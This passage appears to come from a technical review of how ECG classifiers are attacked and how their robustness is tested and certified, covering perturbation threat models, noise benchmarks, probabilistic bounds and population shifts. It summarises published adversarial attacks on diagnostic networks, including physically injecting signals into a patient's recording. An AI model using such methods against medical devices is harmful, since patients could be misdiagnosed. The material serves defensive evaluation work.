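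The attack targeted a 13-layer network that classified single-lead rhythm strips with 88% accuracy. It changed the predicted class of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. *CPR* (2025), a later paper on training robust ECG models, still describes such perturbations as a severe threat.

Many variations of the successful perturbations also fooled the network, so the original successes weren't rare accidents. When Han and colleagues added random noise to the perturbations and smoothed them again, they still got adversarial examples for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. They did this 1,000 times for one recording, and the network was wrong every time. They could also fool the network by joining the left half of one altered trace to the right half of another at a point where the two crossed.

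### Why an L∞ certificate covers the smooth attack

Averaging can't produce a value larger than the largest value that goes into it. The kernel weights are positive and add up to 1, so at any sample n

|δₙ| ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ Σⱼ Kᵢ[j] · |θₙ₋ⱼ| ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ ε = ε.

(Near the ends of the recording, part of the kernel may fall outside the signal, but the bound still holds because the remaining weights add up to less than 1.) Every smooth perturbation therefore lies inside the L∞ ball of radius ε, so a certificate for that ball covers the smooth attack. At ε = 10, at most 26% of the recordings that this network classified correctly could have an L∞ certificate, because the other 74% have a known counterexample inside the ball.

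A certificate for the smooth set alone would not protect against ordinary PGD, because the full ball contains perturbations that the smooth set does not, such as a full-height square wave. With Han and colleagues' five kernels, a smooth perturbation can change by at most about 0.33ε from one sample to the next, compared with 2ε in the full ball.

Such a certificate should still be easier to obtain. Averaging is a linear operation, so a tester could merge it with the network's first layer and apply interval or linear bounds to θ instead of δ. The ranges at the first layer's output would never be wider than those for the full ball and would often be much narrower. Han and colleagues recommend mathematical proofs of robustness but don't provide one.

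The smooth set leaves out sharp changes, such as a spike from a loose electrode or a new notch in the QRS complex. It keeps slow changes, such as a raised ST segment, at nearly their full height. Slow changes hardly matter at 10 µV, but at ε = 0.1 mV the set would contain changes that could alter the correct diagnosis. Smoothing each lead of a 12-lead recording separately could still violate the arithmetic that links the limb leads.

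### Limiting roughness instead of size

Chen and colleagues measure the roughness of a perturbation by the variance of the differences between neighbouring samples:

d_smooth(δ) = var(δ₂ − δ₁, δ₃ − δ₂, …, δ_d − δ_{d−1}).

The ECGadv attack searches for the perturbation with the lowest d_smooth that makes the network output a chosen label. d_smooth is zero for a constant offset, whose differences are all zero, and for a straight-line drift of any slope, whose differences are all equal. Slow waves have a very low d_smooth. For example, when sampled at 300 Hz, baseline wander with an amplitude of 0.1 mV and a frequency of 0.3 Hz has the same d_smooth as a jitter that alternates between +0.22 µV and −0.22 µV.

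The set of all perturbations with d_smooth below some limit would therefore include arbitrarily large voltages. A classifier could be certified against this set only if offsets and linear drifts of any size left its output unchanged. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem in their attack by keeping the mean and variance of the altered recording fixed, so that the software's normalization can't easily undo the perturbation. They also tried a version that adds 0.01 times the perturbation's squared L2 norm to d_smooth.

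The attacks targeted a 34-layer network and used 1,300 recordings that it had classified correctly, aiming for each of the three wrong labels in turn. Of these 3,900 attacks, one failed with d_smooth and none failed with the combined measure. With the L2 measure alone, the success rate fell to 95.0% for attacks meant to change "other rhythm" to "normal". People without medical training also judged the d_smooth versions to be closer to the originals than the L2 versions were.

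These rates aren't comparable with Han and colleagues' 74%, because the smooth attack had to stay within ε, while ECGadv had no limit on perturbation size. ECGadv's success rates show that nearly every recording has a perturbation that works, but not that the perturbation is small.

### Limiting the frequency band

A frequency limit allows only perturbations whose Fourier transform is zero outside a chosen band, usually with a limit on their size as well. Tiwari's University of Texas at Arlington thesis, *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, used such limits to find which frequencies a network depends on. On heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz reduced performance the most. Protecting the band from 5 to 20 Hz, which contains much of the QRS complex, made the ECG models considerably more robust, so this band evidently matters too. Rare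 classes were more vulnerable than common ones.

Slow perturbations do the most damage, and they are hard to filter out. Device filters that remove drift below 0.05 Hz leave nearly all of the 0–5 Hz band intact. A filter that removed the whole band would also remove much of the T wave and the ST segment.

A band limit can make certification easier because it leaves fewer directions to protect. A signal confined to 0–5 Hz has only about 1,200 independent components (two per cycle, for 50 cycles in each of 12 leads), compared with 60,000 samples in the full recording. If randomized smoothing adds noise only in that band, the noise can be about seven times stronger in each direction for the same average disturbance of the trace. At 0.1 mV of noise and p_A = 0.99, this raises the certified L2 radius from 0.233 mV to about 1.65 mV, but only for perturbations inside the band. The larger radius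 is still a tenth of the L2 size of 0.1 mV baseline wander in all leads. Since networks seem especially sensitive to these frequencies, p_A may well be lower than 0.99.

A 0–5 Hz limit excludes brief changes. A perturbation within this limit can't rise and fall inside a single 80 ms ST segment without also disturbing the signal around it.

### Stretching and compressing time

A one-sample delay of the whole recording has an L2 size of about 5.4 mV, even though nobody would call it a different ECG. Dynamic time warping (DTW) is a distance that tolerates such delays. It matches the samples of one signal to those of the other in order, may match one sample to several, and uses the matching with the lowest total cost:

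DTW(x, z) = min over alignments P of Σ d(xᵢ, zⱼ), summed over the pairs (i, j) in P.

The perturbation set contains every change that keeps the DTW distance below a limit. DTW uses the alignment that gives the smallest distance. One allowed alignment matches each sample to the one at the same position, which gives the ordinary Euclidean distance, so the DTW distance is never larger than the Euclidean distance. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, use this to prove that the DTW set strictly contains the L2 ball for the same limit, which means an L2 certificate covers only part of the DTW set.

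Finding the best alignment is slow. Chen and colleagues considered a differentiable version of DTW for ECGadv, but it took 12 seconds per step, compared with 0.05 seconds for d_smooth. Belkhouja and colleagues instead fix a random alignment before the attack starts. The distance under that alignment is never lower than the true DTW distance, so a perturbation that keeps it within the limit also keeps the DTW distance within the limit. With full access to the network, their attack reached its target label every time on five datasets, including one of atrial fibrillation recordings.

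Unrestricted warping is a poor threat model for rhythm, however. If the signal between two beats is flat, one beat can move 100 ms earlier with almost no DTW distance from the original, because DTW can align flat stretches of different lengths. Shifting many beats by different amounts makes a regular rhythm irregular, as in atrial fibrillation. Warping can also widen a QRS complex. Testers can limit these changes by matching only samples that are at most w steps apart. At 500 Hz, w = 4 allows shifts of up to 8 ms, which should not make a regular rhythm look like atrial fibrillation.

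Liu, Alpcan and colleagues (2026), in *Fortifying Time Series*, derived what they describe as the first certificate for DTW. It starts from an L2 radius r obtained by randomized smoothing and draws an envelope around the recording, which runs from the lowest to the highest value within w steps of each sample. Their method uses a lower bound on the DTW distance that is zero for every signal inside the envelope. The L2 ball must therefore be large enough to contain the whole envelope before it can guarantee anything. If R is the L2 distance from the recording to the farthest signal in the envelope, and M is the largest distance at any one time step, the certified DTW radius is

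e = 0 if r ≤ R, and e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R.

This works poorly for ECGs because QRS complexes are steep. For the QRS complexes in the earlier delay example, which rise 1 mV in 20 ms, the envelope with w = 4 extends 0.4 mV from the trace at each sample, and R is at least 21 mV for the whole recording. A certified L2 radius of 0.233 mV would therefore give a DTW radius of zero. Making r exceed R at p_A = 0.99 would require noise of about 9 mV, about nine times the height of the QRS complex.

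Liu and colleagues obtained positive radii on windows of 50 time steps for 11% to 99.9% of inputs, depending on the dataset and model. They attributed the weaker results on two datasets to many channels and high variance, and a 12-lead ECG has both. They studied anomaly detection and left classification to future work.

### Keeping summary statistics fixed

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, allow any change that preserves certain statistics of the signal:

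|Sᵢ(x′) − Sᵢ(x)| ≤ εᵢ for each statistic Sᵢ and each channel.

They chose the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness or kurtosis. The attack replaces the signal with a polynomial in its own values and adjusts the coefficients. They argue against norm balls partly because a ball around one signal can include signals from other classes. In one dataset, some signals from different classes were at most 0.3 apart in L2 distance, about the size of an average FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.3. Their main experiments used chemical, movement and synthetic data but no ECGs.

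The choice of statistics is a serious problem for ECGs because none of the five depends on the order of the samples. Reversing or shuffling an ECG's samples leaves its mean, standard deviation, skewness, kurtosis and root mean square unchanged. So even when every εᵢ is zero, the set contains recordings with a different diagnosis and others that aren't ECGs at all.

This also undermines Belkhouja and Doppa's certificate. At most, it protects the majority vote against a constant offset in each channel, which an ordinary drift filter would remove. Their theorem compares Gaussian noise with mean zero to Gaussian noise with a shifted mean. They conclude from it that the label can't change for any signal whose channel means stay within a certified distance of the original's, but if that were true, all ECGs with a mean of zero would have to get the same label.

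The printed bound needs correcting even for offsets. It relies on a divergence between two Gaussian distributions. The standard formula for this divergence multiplies the squared shift by the inverse of the noise covariance, but the paper multiplies by the covariance itself. This would give the result units of millivolts to the fourth power, although a divergence has no units.

### Perturbations from an autoencoder

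Another approach learns the shape of real ECGs from data. An autoencoder has an encoder, Enc, which turns a recording into a list of learned features, and a decoder, Dec, which turns the features back into a recording. The attack changes the features:

x′ = Dec(Enc(x) + η), with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

The decoder is meant to produce only plausible ECGs, keeping x′ on the "manifold" of real signals. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) used such perturbations to train a network that detects low ejection fraction in children, many with congenital heart disease. They trained on up to 124,265 ECGs and tested on 54,230.

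The method helped most when data were scarce. With 10% of the training data, the AUROC for detecting an ejection fraction of 30% or less in patients with pacemakers was 0.59 with ordinary training and 0.67 with the new method. Applying the perturbations directly to the signal gave 0.63. All three scores are on unaltered recordings, and Yang and colleagues report no attack success rate or certificate, so their results support using the perturbations in training but don't measure robustness.

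The size of their perturbation set is also unclear. They give a limit of 0.5 but take 20 steps of 0.001, so a search that starts at zero can't move any feature by more than 0.02.

A threat model built on an autoencoder is hard to audit. The autoencoder rarely reproduces its input exactly, so even η = 0 changes the recording, and the perturbation set may not contain the original ECG. The set also lacks any detail the decoder can't produce, so it might exclude the unusual waveforms of rare patients. A plausible ECG also may not have the same label as the original. A path along the manifold can lead from a healthy heart's ECG to a failing heart's, and for ejection fraction, no one reading the ECGs can reliably tell where the label should change.

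### Surviving filters and unknown timing

Someone who injects a signal while the ECG is being recorded can't choose each sample freely. The device will filter the perturbation, and the attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording starts. Chen and colleagues modelled both constraints. They removed the filtered frequencies from the perturbation during the search and minimized

E[D(t(x′), t(x))] + c · E[−log P(target | t(x′))],

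where t is a random time shift, D is the distance measure and c sets the balance between the two terms. They also set a minimum distance as well as a maximum, because a perturbation that is too small wouldn't work on other people's recordings.

Each perturbation was made from a single recording and tested on 100 others from the same class, with 200 random shifts. Average success rates ranged from 97% to 100%, depending on the original and target labels and the filter. These perturbations lasted the full 30 seconds, and shorter ones usually succeeded less often. The whole experiment ran in software.

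According to Chen and colleagues, Kune and colleagues showed in 2013 that low-power electromagnetic signals could corrupt the measurements of cardiac devices. The attack needed no access to the stored recording, but Kune and colleagues did not design the signals to fool a classifier.

Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, did design them for that purpose. They targeted a network that labels single heartbeats and optimized short perturbations to make it report one of two kinds of premature beat. In simulation, the perturbations succeeded 65.4% of the time for one kind and 56.2% for the other. They then added the perturbations to a healthy volunteer's ECG through a wired connection. In each two-minute trial they injected 40 perturbations, and the network reported only about three to five extra abnormal beats. Without any attack,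 the network mislabelled about 8% of the volunteer's normal beats.

The attack needs physical access to the recording equipment and inside knowledge of the network, so Ono and colleagues consider hospital staff the most likely attackers. The two perturbations reached 19% and 40% of the height of a normalized beat, and the researchers acknowledge that a specialist looking at the trace could become suspicious. Better equipment might raise the success rate, but on this evidence physical injection is a much weaker threat than editing the file.

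### Which sets have certificates

An L∞ certificate covers smooth, band-limited and physically injected perturbations that stay within ε, provided the tester measures their size at the stage where the certificate applies. However, covering these perturbations can require an ε so large that the L∞ ball also contains diagnostic ST elevation. For example, the smaller of Ono and colleagues' perturbations would reach 0.19 mV on a beat 1 mV tall, and a ball of that radius has this problem.

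| Perturbation set | Certificate | Attack results |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, limited by ε | Any L∞ certificate of radius ε | 74% of correctly classified recordings changed class |
| Low d_smooth | None | 3,899 of 3,900 targeted attacks succeeded |
| Frequency band with a size limit | Any certificate for the same norm and size | 0–5 Hz the most damaging band |
| Time warping | For anomaly detectors only | Every white-box attack reached its target |
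| Fixed summary statistics | At most for a constant offset, after correction | Tested mainly on signals other than ECGs |
| Autoencoder | None | None; used for training |
| Filtered, with unknown timing | Any L∞ certificate at least as large as the perturbation | 97–100% in simulation; 3–5 extra abnormal beats from 40 physical injections |

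## Noise distributions and shifts in the patient population

A perturbation set treats all its members alike, however unlikely they are. Two other threat models use probabilities, and both are called "distribution-based". A noise distribution randomly disturbs recordings from the same patients, for instance with muscle interference. A population shift changes the collection of recordings, for instance when the classifier is moved to a hospital with different patients or machines. A classifier can do well under either of these two models and badly under the other.

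### Four kinds of noise

Baseline wander is a slow drift of the whole trace, mostly from breathing and body movement. It usually lies below 0.5 Hz, so a filter can remove most of it but may distort the ST segment. Mains hum is a steady wave at 50 or 60 Hz from electrical wiring, and a narrow filter removes it.

Muscle noise comes from the electrical activity of muscles other than the heart, and it is harder to remove because its frequencies overlap with those of the QRS complex. Electrode motion noise arises when the skin stretches or an electrode shifts. *ARTA* (2026), a paper on timing heartbeats with wearable devices, lists the effects of electrode motion noise as spikes that resemble QRS complexes, jumps in the baseline, missed beats and false detections.

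Most noise tests draw on PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, which dates from 1984. Its makers put standard ECG recorders on physically active volunteers, with the electrodes placed on the limbs where the heartbeat did not show. From these recordings they assembled three half-hour noise records, which contain mostly baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion, respectively. PhysioNet describes electrode motion as the most troublesome, since it can look like ectopic beats (beats that start in the wrong part of the heart) and simple filters can't easily remove it. The database has no recording of mains hum, so researchers have to simulate it, as *TrustFlow-ECG* (2026) does.

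### Adding recorded noise at a set level

A tester picks a random excerpt v from a noise recording, multiplies it by a factor a and adds it to the ECG, so δ = a·v. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB), determines the factor:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_ECG / (a²P_v)), so a = √(P_ECG / (P_v · 10^(SNR/10))).

P_ECG and P_v are the powers, or mean squared voltages, of the ECG and the noise excerpt. At 0 dB the noise has the same power as the ECG, and raising the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB roughly halves the noise voltage. The database includes versions of two clean ECGs with electrode motion noise added at six levels, from 24 dB down to −6 dB.

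Researchers measure the power of an ECG in different ways. Some average over the whole recording, including the flat stretches between beats. PhysioNet's convention, which *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (2026) follows, uses the power of a sine wave with the same peak-to-peak height as the QRS complex. Take an ECG that is flat except for 12 triangular spikes in ten seconds, each 1 mV tall and 40 ms wide. Its root-mean-square voltage is 0.13 mV by the average and 0.35 mV by the QRS convention. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB, the noise therefore has a root-mean-square voltage of 0.06 mV by the average and 0.18 mV by the QRS convention.

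The noise recordings have only two channels, so testing a 12-lead classifier requires further assumptions about how noise appears across the leads. *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* alternates the two channels across the 12 leads and scales the noise separately for each lead. A real disturbance at one limb electrode would affect several leads in fixed proportions, so noise made this way can violate the equations that relate the limb leads.

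The tester also has to decide what counts as the correct output for a noisy ECG. PhysioNet copies the beat labels from the clean ECG, so the correct labels are known even where noise makes the trace unreadable. This is reasonable for counting beats, since the beats occurred even if noise hides them, but less so for a heart attack classifier. Noise of 0.18 mV is about as large as the ST elevation that the classifier has to detect, so declining to answer may be the best response.

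### From random draws to a bound on failure

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, proposed measuring robustness by the probability of failure. They argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that this probability is below a threshold. For a recording x with correct label y, a noise distribution N and a limit ρ, the requirement is

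P(f(x + δ) ≠ y) ≤ ρ, with δ drawn from N.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call this probabilistic robustness and train networks to achieve it on as many inputs as possible. They argue that a few rare perturbations cause most of the accuracy loss in adversarial training, and that ignoring them avoids the loss. On a standard set of small photographs, their method beat the alternatives by six percentage points when networks had to withstand 99% of the perturbations in an L∞ ball.

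A tester can check the requirement without knowing anything about the network's interior. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on p at 95% confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 3,000 draws produce no failures, the failure probability is therefore at most about 0.1%. One failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about three million draws without a failure.

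The meaning of the 0.1% limit depends on how the tester distributed the noise excerpts. If all 3,000 were added to one patient's ECG, the limit applies only to that ECG. If one was added to each of 3,000 patients' ECGs, the limit applies to the average failure rate over patients, and up to one patient in a thousand could have an ECG that fails under every excerpt. Establishing a separate 0.1% limit for each of 1,000 patients, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold together, would take about 9,900 excerpts per patient.

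Counting dependent draws as independent makes the limit on the failure probability much too low. *TrustFlow-ECG*, a method for restoring noisy recordings, has a main test set of 4,000 ten-second windows taken from only eight ECG records. If a classifier got all 4,000 right, a calculation that treated the windows as independent would put the failure probability below 0.075%. For new patients, the relevant sample size is closer to eight, and eight successes in eight patients are consistent with failure in up to 31% of patients.

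Direct sampling is too slow for very rare failures, so Webb and colleagues adapted a technique called adaptive multi-level splitting. It breaks one rare event into several fairly common ones:

1. Draw, say, 1,000 perturbations from the noise distribution and calculate how close each comes to causing an error.
2. Keep the 10% that come closest.
3. Copy these until there are 1,000 again, and move each copy by random steps that follow the noise distribution but never take it further from an error than the cutoff just reached.
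4. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of the perturbations are actual errors.

If it takes six rounds to reach failure and a tenth of the copies survive each round, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With ten random steps per copy, this takes roughly 60,000 runs of the classifier. Unlike direct sampling, the method doesn't give a simple confidence limit for its estimate. The random steps also require a formula for how likely each perturbation is, which a half-hour noise recording doesn't provide. A tester would have to build a statistical model of the noise, or vary only the starting point and strength of the excerpt.

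### How classifiers have done under noise

*Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* compared networks trained on clean and on noisy recordings. The researchers filtered recordings from 2,678 patients with atrial fibrillation, ST depression or a normal ECG, then added noise from the PhysioNet database. They converted lead II into either a scalogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time, or an attractor image, which shows the shape of the waveform but leaves out the heart rate. They then retrained ResNet-50, an existing image classifier, on these images.

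The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive calls that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. On clean recordings it was 0.79 for scalograms and 0.70 for attractors. For networks trained on clean recordings, it fell by about 0.1 with scalograms and 0.2 with attractors when the test recordings contained muscle noise, electrode motion or all the noise types together, but by less than 0.04 under baseline wander. For networks trained on noisy recordings, it fell by less than 0.05 when they were tested on clean ones. Performance dropped most on normal ECGs, which would mean false alarms in a clinic.

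Each noise type alone was weaker than the stated 5 to 10 dB suggests. The researchers set that level for the sum of the three types, then used the same scaling factor for each type alone. Some recordings were also shorter than ten seconds, too short to contain much slow drift, so the good result under baseline wander is not very informative.

More recent tests cover ECG foundation models, which are large networks trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of ECGs before they are adapted to a particular task. In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) added recorded noise to PTB-XL at −10 to 0 dB, so the noise was up to ten times as powerful as the signal. AUROC over all 71 PTB-XL labels fell surprisingly little, from 0.915 to 0.912 for their own model and from 0.874 to 0.869 for an earlier model, ECG-FM.

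These results may overstate the models' robustness to noise. Each lead had only a 50% chance of receiving noise, so a typical recording kept about six clean leads. Nguyen and colleagues had also fine-tuned every model on noise from the same database as the test noise. Finally, AUROC can stay high despite many false alarms when a label is rare. ECG-FM's AUROC for rhythm labels fell only from 0.967 to 0.953, but its average precision (the share of positive calls that are correct, averaged over thresholds) fell from 0.601 to 0.524.

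Models without such fine-tuning can do much worse. *TRACE* (2026) tested ten classifiers, including two foundation models, ECGFounder and HeartLang, without retraining them. The table shows F1 scores on PTB-XL, in percent.

| Classifier | Clean | Gaussian noise | Slow drift | Two leads missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet1D | 72.2 | 71.8 | 30.4 | 63.1 |
| HeartLang | 68.8 | 67.6 | 21.8 | 55.2 |
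| ECGFounder | 71.2 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| TRACE | 72.6 | 72.1 | 52.1 | 67.3 |

The drift was a 0.2 Hz sine wave added to all leads after a filter that removes everything below 0.5 Hz. In normal operation the filter would have removed the drift, so the scores show how much these classifiers depend on the filter, which matters if a hospital's software omits it. The table also cannot show that drift is inherently worse than Gaussian noise, because the drift had 12.5 times the power. Relative to each lead, its SNR was 3 dB, compared with 14 dB for the Gaussian noise.

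ECGFounder, trained on more than ten million recordings, withstood the drift far better than HeartLang. Foundation models also differed in *Learning General Representation of 12-Lead Electrocardiogram with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2024), which simulated baseline drift and mains hum. KED had one of the best scores on filtered recordings, but its score dropped more sharply than its closest rival's as the noise increased.

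Software can also reject noisy recordings before classification, which removes the worst noise from the classifier's input distribution. But the rejection step needs testing too. *Electrocardiogram Foundation Models for Ambulatory Signal Quality Assessment* applied ECG-FM's built-in "poor data quality" label to 34,505 single-lead windows from portable devices. The AUROC was 0.412, which is worse than guessing.

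### Unfamiliar noise and chosen perturbations

The 0.1% limit applies only to the noise distribution that the tester sampled. Half an hour of muscle noise contains only 180 ten-second excerpts that don't overlap, so 3,000 draws would cover the same material about 17 times. Zero failures would then be strong evidence about that half hour but much weaker evidence about muscle noise in general. Noise recorded from physically active volunteers is also a poor substitute for the noise from a patient with a tremor who is lying still.

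A classifier's failure probability in a clinic can be well above the limit estimated from a noise database, even if the clinic's noise differs only slightly from the database. Suppose the limit is about 0.1%, but 2% of the clinic's noise consists of patterns the database never produces, and the rest follows the database exactly. The failure probability in the clinic could then be as high as 2.1%, and more draws from the database could lower this upper bound only to 2%.

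Against someone who chooses the perturbation, the limit offers no protection. Consider a simple classifier that adds up weighted samples and compares the total with a threshold. Under independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at each of 60,000 samples, it fails 0.1% of the time if the total lies 3.09 standard deviations from the threshold. The noise has a typical L2 size of σ√60,000, or about 245σ. An attacker who pushes every sample in proportion to its weight can cross the threshold with an L2 size of 3.09σ, which is 1.3% of the size of the noise. (Randomized smoothing also relies on random draws, but it protects against chosen perturbations because it classifies by the majority vote.)

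Robey and colleagues' premise is that a few rare perturbations cause most of a classifier's errors. This explains why probabilistic robustness is appealing for noise from loose electrodes, which produces those perturbations only by chance, and why it is limited against attackers, who search for them.

### Moving a population within a Wasserstein ball

A population shift needs a different kind of guarantee, because the recordings in use may come from people who were never in the test. Let P₀ be the distribution of recordings and labels in the test and P the distribution in use. The Wasserstein distance between them is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other:

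W(P, P₀) = min over pairings E[c(z, z₀)].

A pairing matches recordings z from P with recordings z₀ from P₀, and c measures how far apart two matched recordings are, for example by L2 distance or its square. The Wasserstein ball with budget B contains every distribution P with W(P, P₀) ≤ B.

The quantity to bound is the average loss under the worst distribution in the ball. Searching through all distributions is hopeless, but Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, use a dual form that needs only the test distribution:

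max over P in the ball of E_P[L(z)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γB + E_P₀[φ_γ(z₀)] },

where φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of { L(z) − γc(z, z₀) }.

Here γ sets the size of the penalty for changing a recording. For each test recording z₀, φ_γ(z₀) is the highest value of the loss minus the penalty, L(z) − γc(z, z₀), over all changed recordings z, so L(z) can't exceed φ_γ(z₀) + γc(z, z₀) for any pair. Averaging over the pairing with the smallest average c, which is at most B, shows that the right-hand side is an upper bound for any γ. The tester can therefore try several values of γ and keep the lowest bound.

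φ_γ is hard to calculate because it again requires finding a worst-case perturbation. Sinha and colleagues show that the search becomes easy if the loss is smooth and the penalty γ is large enough, because the objective then has a single peak. But a large penalty gives a tight bound only for a small budget. Networks with the common ReLU activation aren't smooth, and finding the worst perturbation for them is computationally intractable in general. If a search misses the peak, it underestimates φ_γ, and the computed value only shows the effect of the attack it found, without bounding the effect of others.

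Their guarantee for the wider population also includes a term for sampling error, which they concede may be too large for security-critical use. For a fixed set of test recordings, the dual form has no such term, but it then covers only shifts that start from those recordings. In their experiments on synthetic points and handwritten digits, the guarantee was nearly tight at the budget used in training.

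The result limits the average loss, and a tester can derive a limit on the error rate from it. When a yes-or-no classifier picks the more probable label, each error adds at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss). So if the average loss is at most 0.2, the error rate is at most 29%.

### Spending an average budget

A Wasserstein ball limits the average movement across recordings, so a few can move far if most barely move. Suppose we measure a recording's movement by the largest change to any sample, and limit the average to 0.01 mV. If 99% of recordings don't move, the other 1% can each move by 1 mV, which is the height of a typical QRS complex and enough to erase or add one.

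The worst distribution need not move any recording that far. If a change of 0.05 mV flips the label of some recordings, the same budget can flip the labels of 20% of the population. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, point out that an attacker can plan for this by skipping inputs that are already misclassified or need too large a change, and using the saved budget on vulnerable ones.

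These figures depend heavily on the choice of transport cost. Sinha and colleagues use the squared distance in their experiments, which penalizes long moves more heavily. With a root-mean-square movement of 0.01 mV, 1% of recordings can move by at most 0.1 mV each. A report that gives a Wasserstein budget without saying whether the cost is squared leaves a tenfold uncertainty about how far that 1% can move.

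### Bounding the loss of accuracy

Kumar and colleagues avoid the search for worst-case perturbations by randomizing the input. Their classifier adds fresh Gaussian noise to each recording once and labels the result. As in randomized smoothing, the noise limits how much a short move can change the chance of a correct label. Averaged over the population, the accuracy can fall by at most

ψ(B) = erf(B / (2√2·σ)),

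where B is the average L2 movement, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1. The proof covers networks of any design. Each input needs one run of the network, and a guarantee for the whole population from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

With σ = 0.1 mV, an average L2 movement of 0.01 mV can lower accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. But changing every sample by 1 µV is an L2 movement of 0.245 mV, for which the bound on the loss is 78 points. For baseline wander of 0.1 mV in all leads, the bound does not rule out an accuracy of zero.

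The method becomes more useful when the distance measures something other than voltage. In their image experiments, Kumar and colleagues randomized the strength of each color and measured distance by how far the colors had shifted, so a change to every pixel could still count as small. This works only if making two changes in a row is the same as making one change with their parameters added together. Multiplying an ECG by 2^θ qualifies. If a new machine amplifies every recording by 10%, then θ = 0.14, and randomizing θ with a standard deviation of 0.5 limits the loss of accuracy to 11 percentage points. But that much randomization routinely makes the trace 40% taller or 30% shorter, which would interfere with any diagnosis that depends on voltage.

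A more basic limitation is that both Kumar and colleagues' certificate and the version of the ball that Sinha and colleagues use for classification treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart, so the share of patients with each label has to stay the same. About 35% of the patients in EchoNext's validation had structural heart disease. A clinic where 10% have it lies outside every such ball, however large, even if the recordings from patients with and without the disease look exactly as they did in the validation.

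### Reweighting subgroups

Reweighting handles changes of this kind. It keeps the recordings in each subgroup the same and changes only how common the subgroups are. If subgroup g makes up a share π_g of the patients and has an error rate e_g, the overall error rate is

Σ π_g e_g.

The tester then finds the largest value of this sum over all the shares that the threat model allows. Without limits on the shares, this maximum is the error rate of the worst subgroup. A narrower threat model might cap each group at double its original share. Sinha and colleagues note that methods that limit a statistical divergence between distributions work well when the possible inputs stay the same, whereas a Wasserstein ball also includes distributions with inputs that weren't in the test.

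Some of the patient subgroups that matter are already known. The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes a study by Yagi and colleagues of four models for detecting low ejection fraction. All four did worse in patients with atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block (a conduction fault that widens the QRS complex) or a pacemaker rhythm. If a model's error rate is 30% in these patients and 10% in everyone else, then even with no change to any individual recording, its overall error rate will be 11% at a hospital where they make up 5% of patients and 14% at one where they make up 20%.

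Reweighting also shows why average error can be the wrong quantity to bound. EchoNext has a sensitivity of 73.7% and a specificity of 75.2%, so when 35% of patients have the disease, 61% of its alerts are correct. If only 10% have the disease and both rates stay the same, 25% of its alerts are correct. Overall accuracy is about 75% in both cases, so a guarantee about accuracy would not rule out this drop in the share of correct alerts.

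The method depends on the tester recording the right subgroups and including enough patients in each. If a test includes 100 patients with pacemakers and the classifier makes no errors on them, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate for that group is still about 3%.

### Measured drops between hospitals and devices

Most published tests at other hospitals find some loss of performance, but its size varies widely. EchoNext-Mini's AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.790 at a different hospital, which is fairly typical of models that detect structural heart disease. In Yagi and colleagues' study, two models had the same AUROC on their own data, but elsewhere one lost about six times as much as the other.

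When a classifier is used on a new population, the largest performance losses often come from keeping its decision threshold fixed. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* reviews models that predict death or future atrial fibrillation from an ECG. Their AUROC fell by 5 to 20% when tested on outside data. One mortality model had a specificity of 75.8% at the academic center that developed it and 32.8% in the UK Biobank research cohort. According to the review, prevalence doesn't directly affect specificity, so different populations may need different thresholds.

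*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) compared three methods of classifying heartbeats across four datasets. Its own method had an F1 score, pooled over all beats, of 0.90 to 0.98 when trained and tested on the same dataset. When trained on either of the two most useful training sets and tested on a different dataset, it averaged 0.824, while an ordinary one-dimensional ResNet averaged 0.459. The paper attributes the drops to differences in sampling rate, leads, recording device and how common each beat type is.

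| Task | Measure | Own data | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction, Massachusetts General model | AUROC | 0.914 | 0.905 |
| Low ejection fraction, Keio University model | AUROC | 0.914 | 0.856 |
| Mortality, tested in the UK Biobank | Specificity | 75.8% | 32.8% |
| Heartbeat type, DeepArrhythmia | Pooled F1 | 0.90–0.98 | 0.824 on average |

Losing leads can reduce a classifier's performance more than changing hospitals does. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) simulated the move from a hospital machine to a portable device by giving models only lead I instead of all 12 leads. On the CPSC-Extra benchmark, all eight models scored lower with lead I alone, and ECGFounder's score fell from 89.4 to 36.2. A real portable device would also have different electrodes and filters, so the simulation probably underestimates the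 loss.

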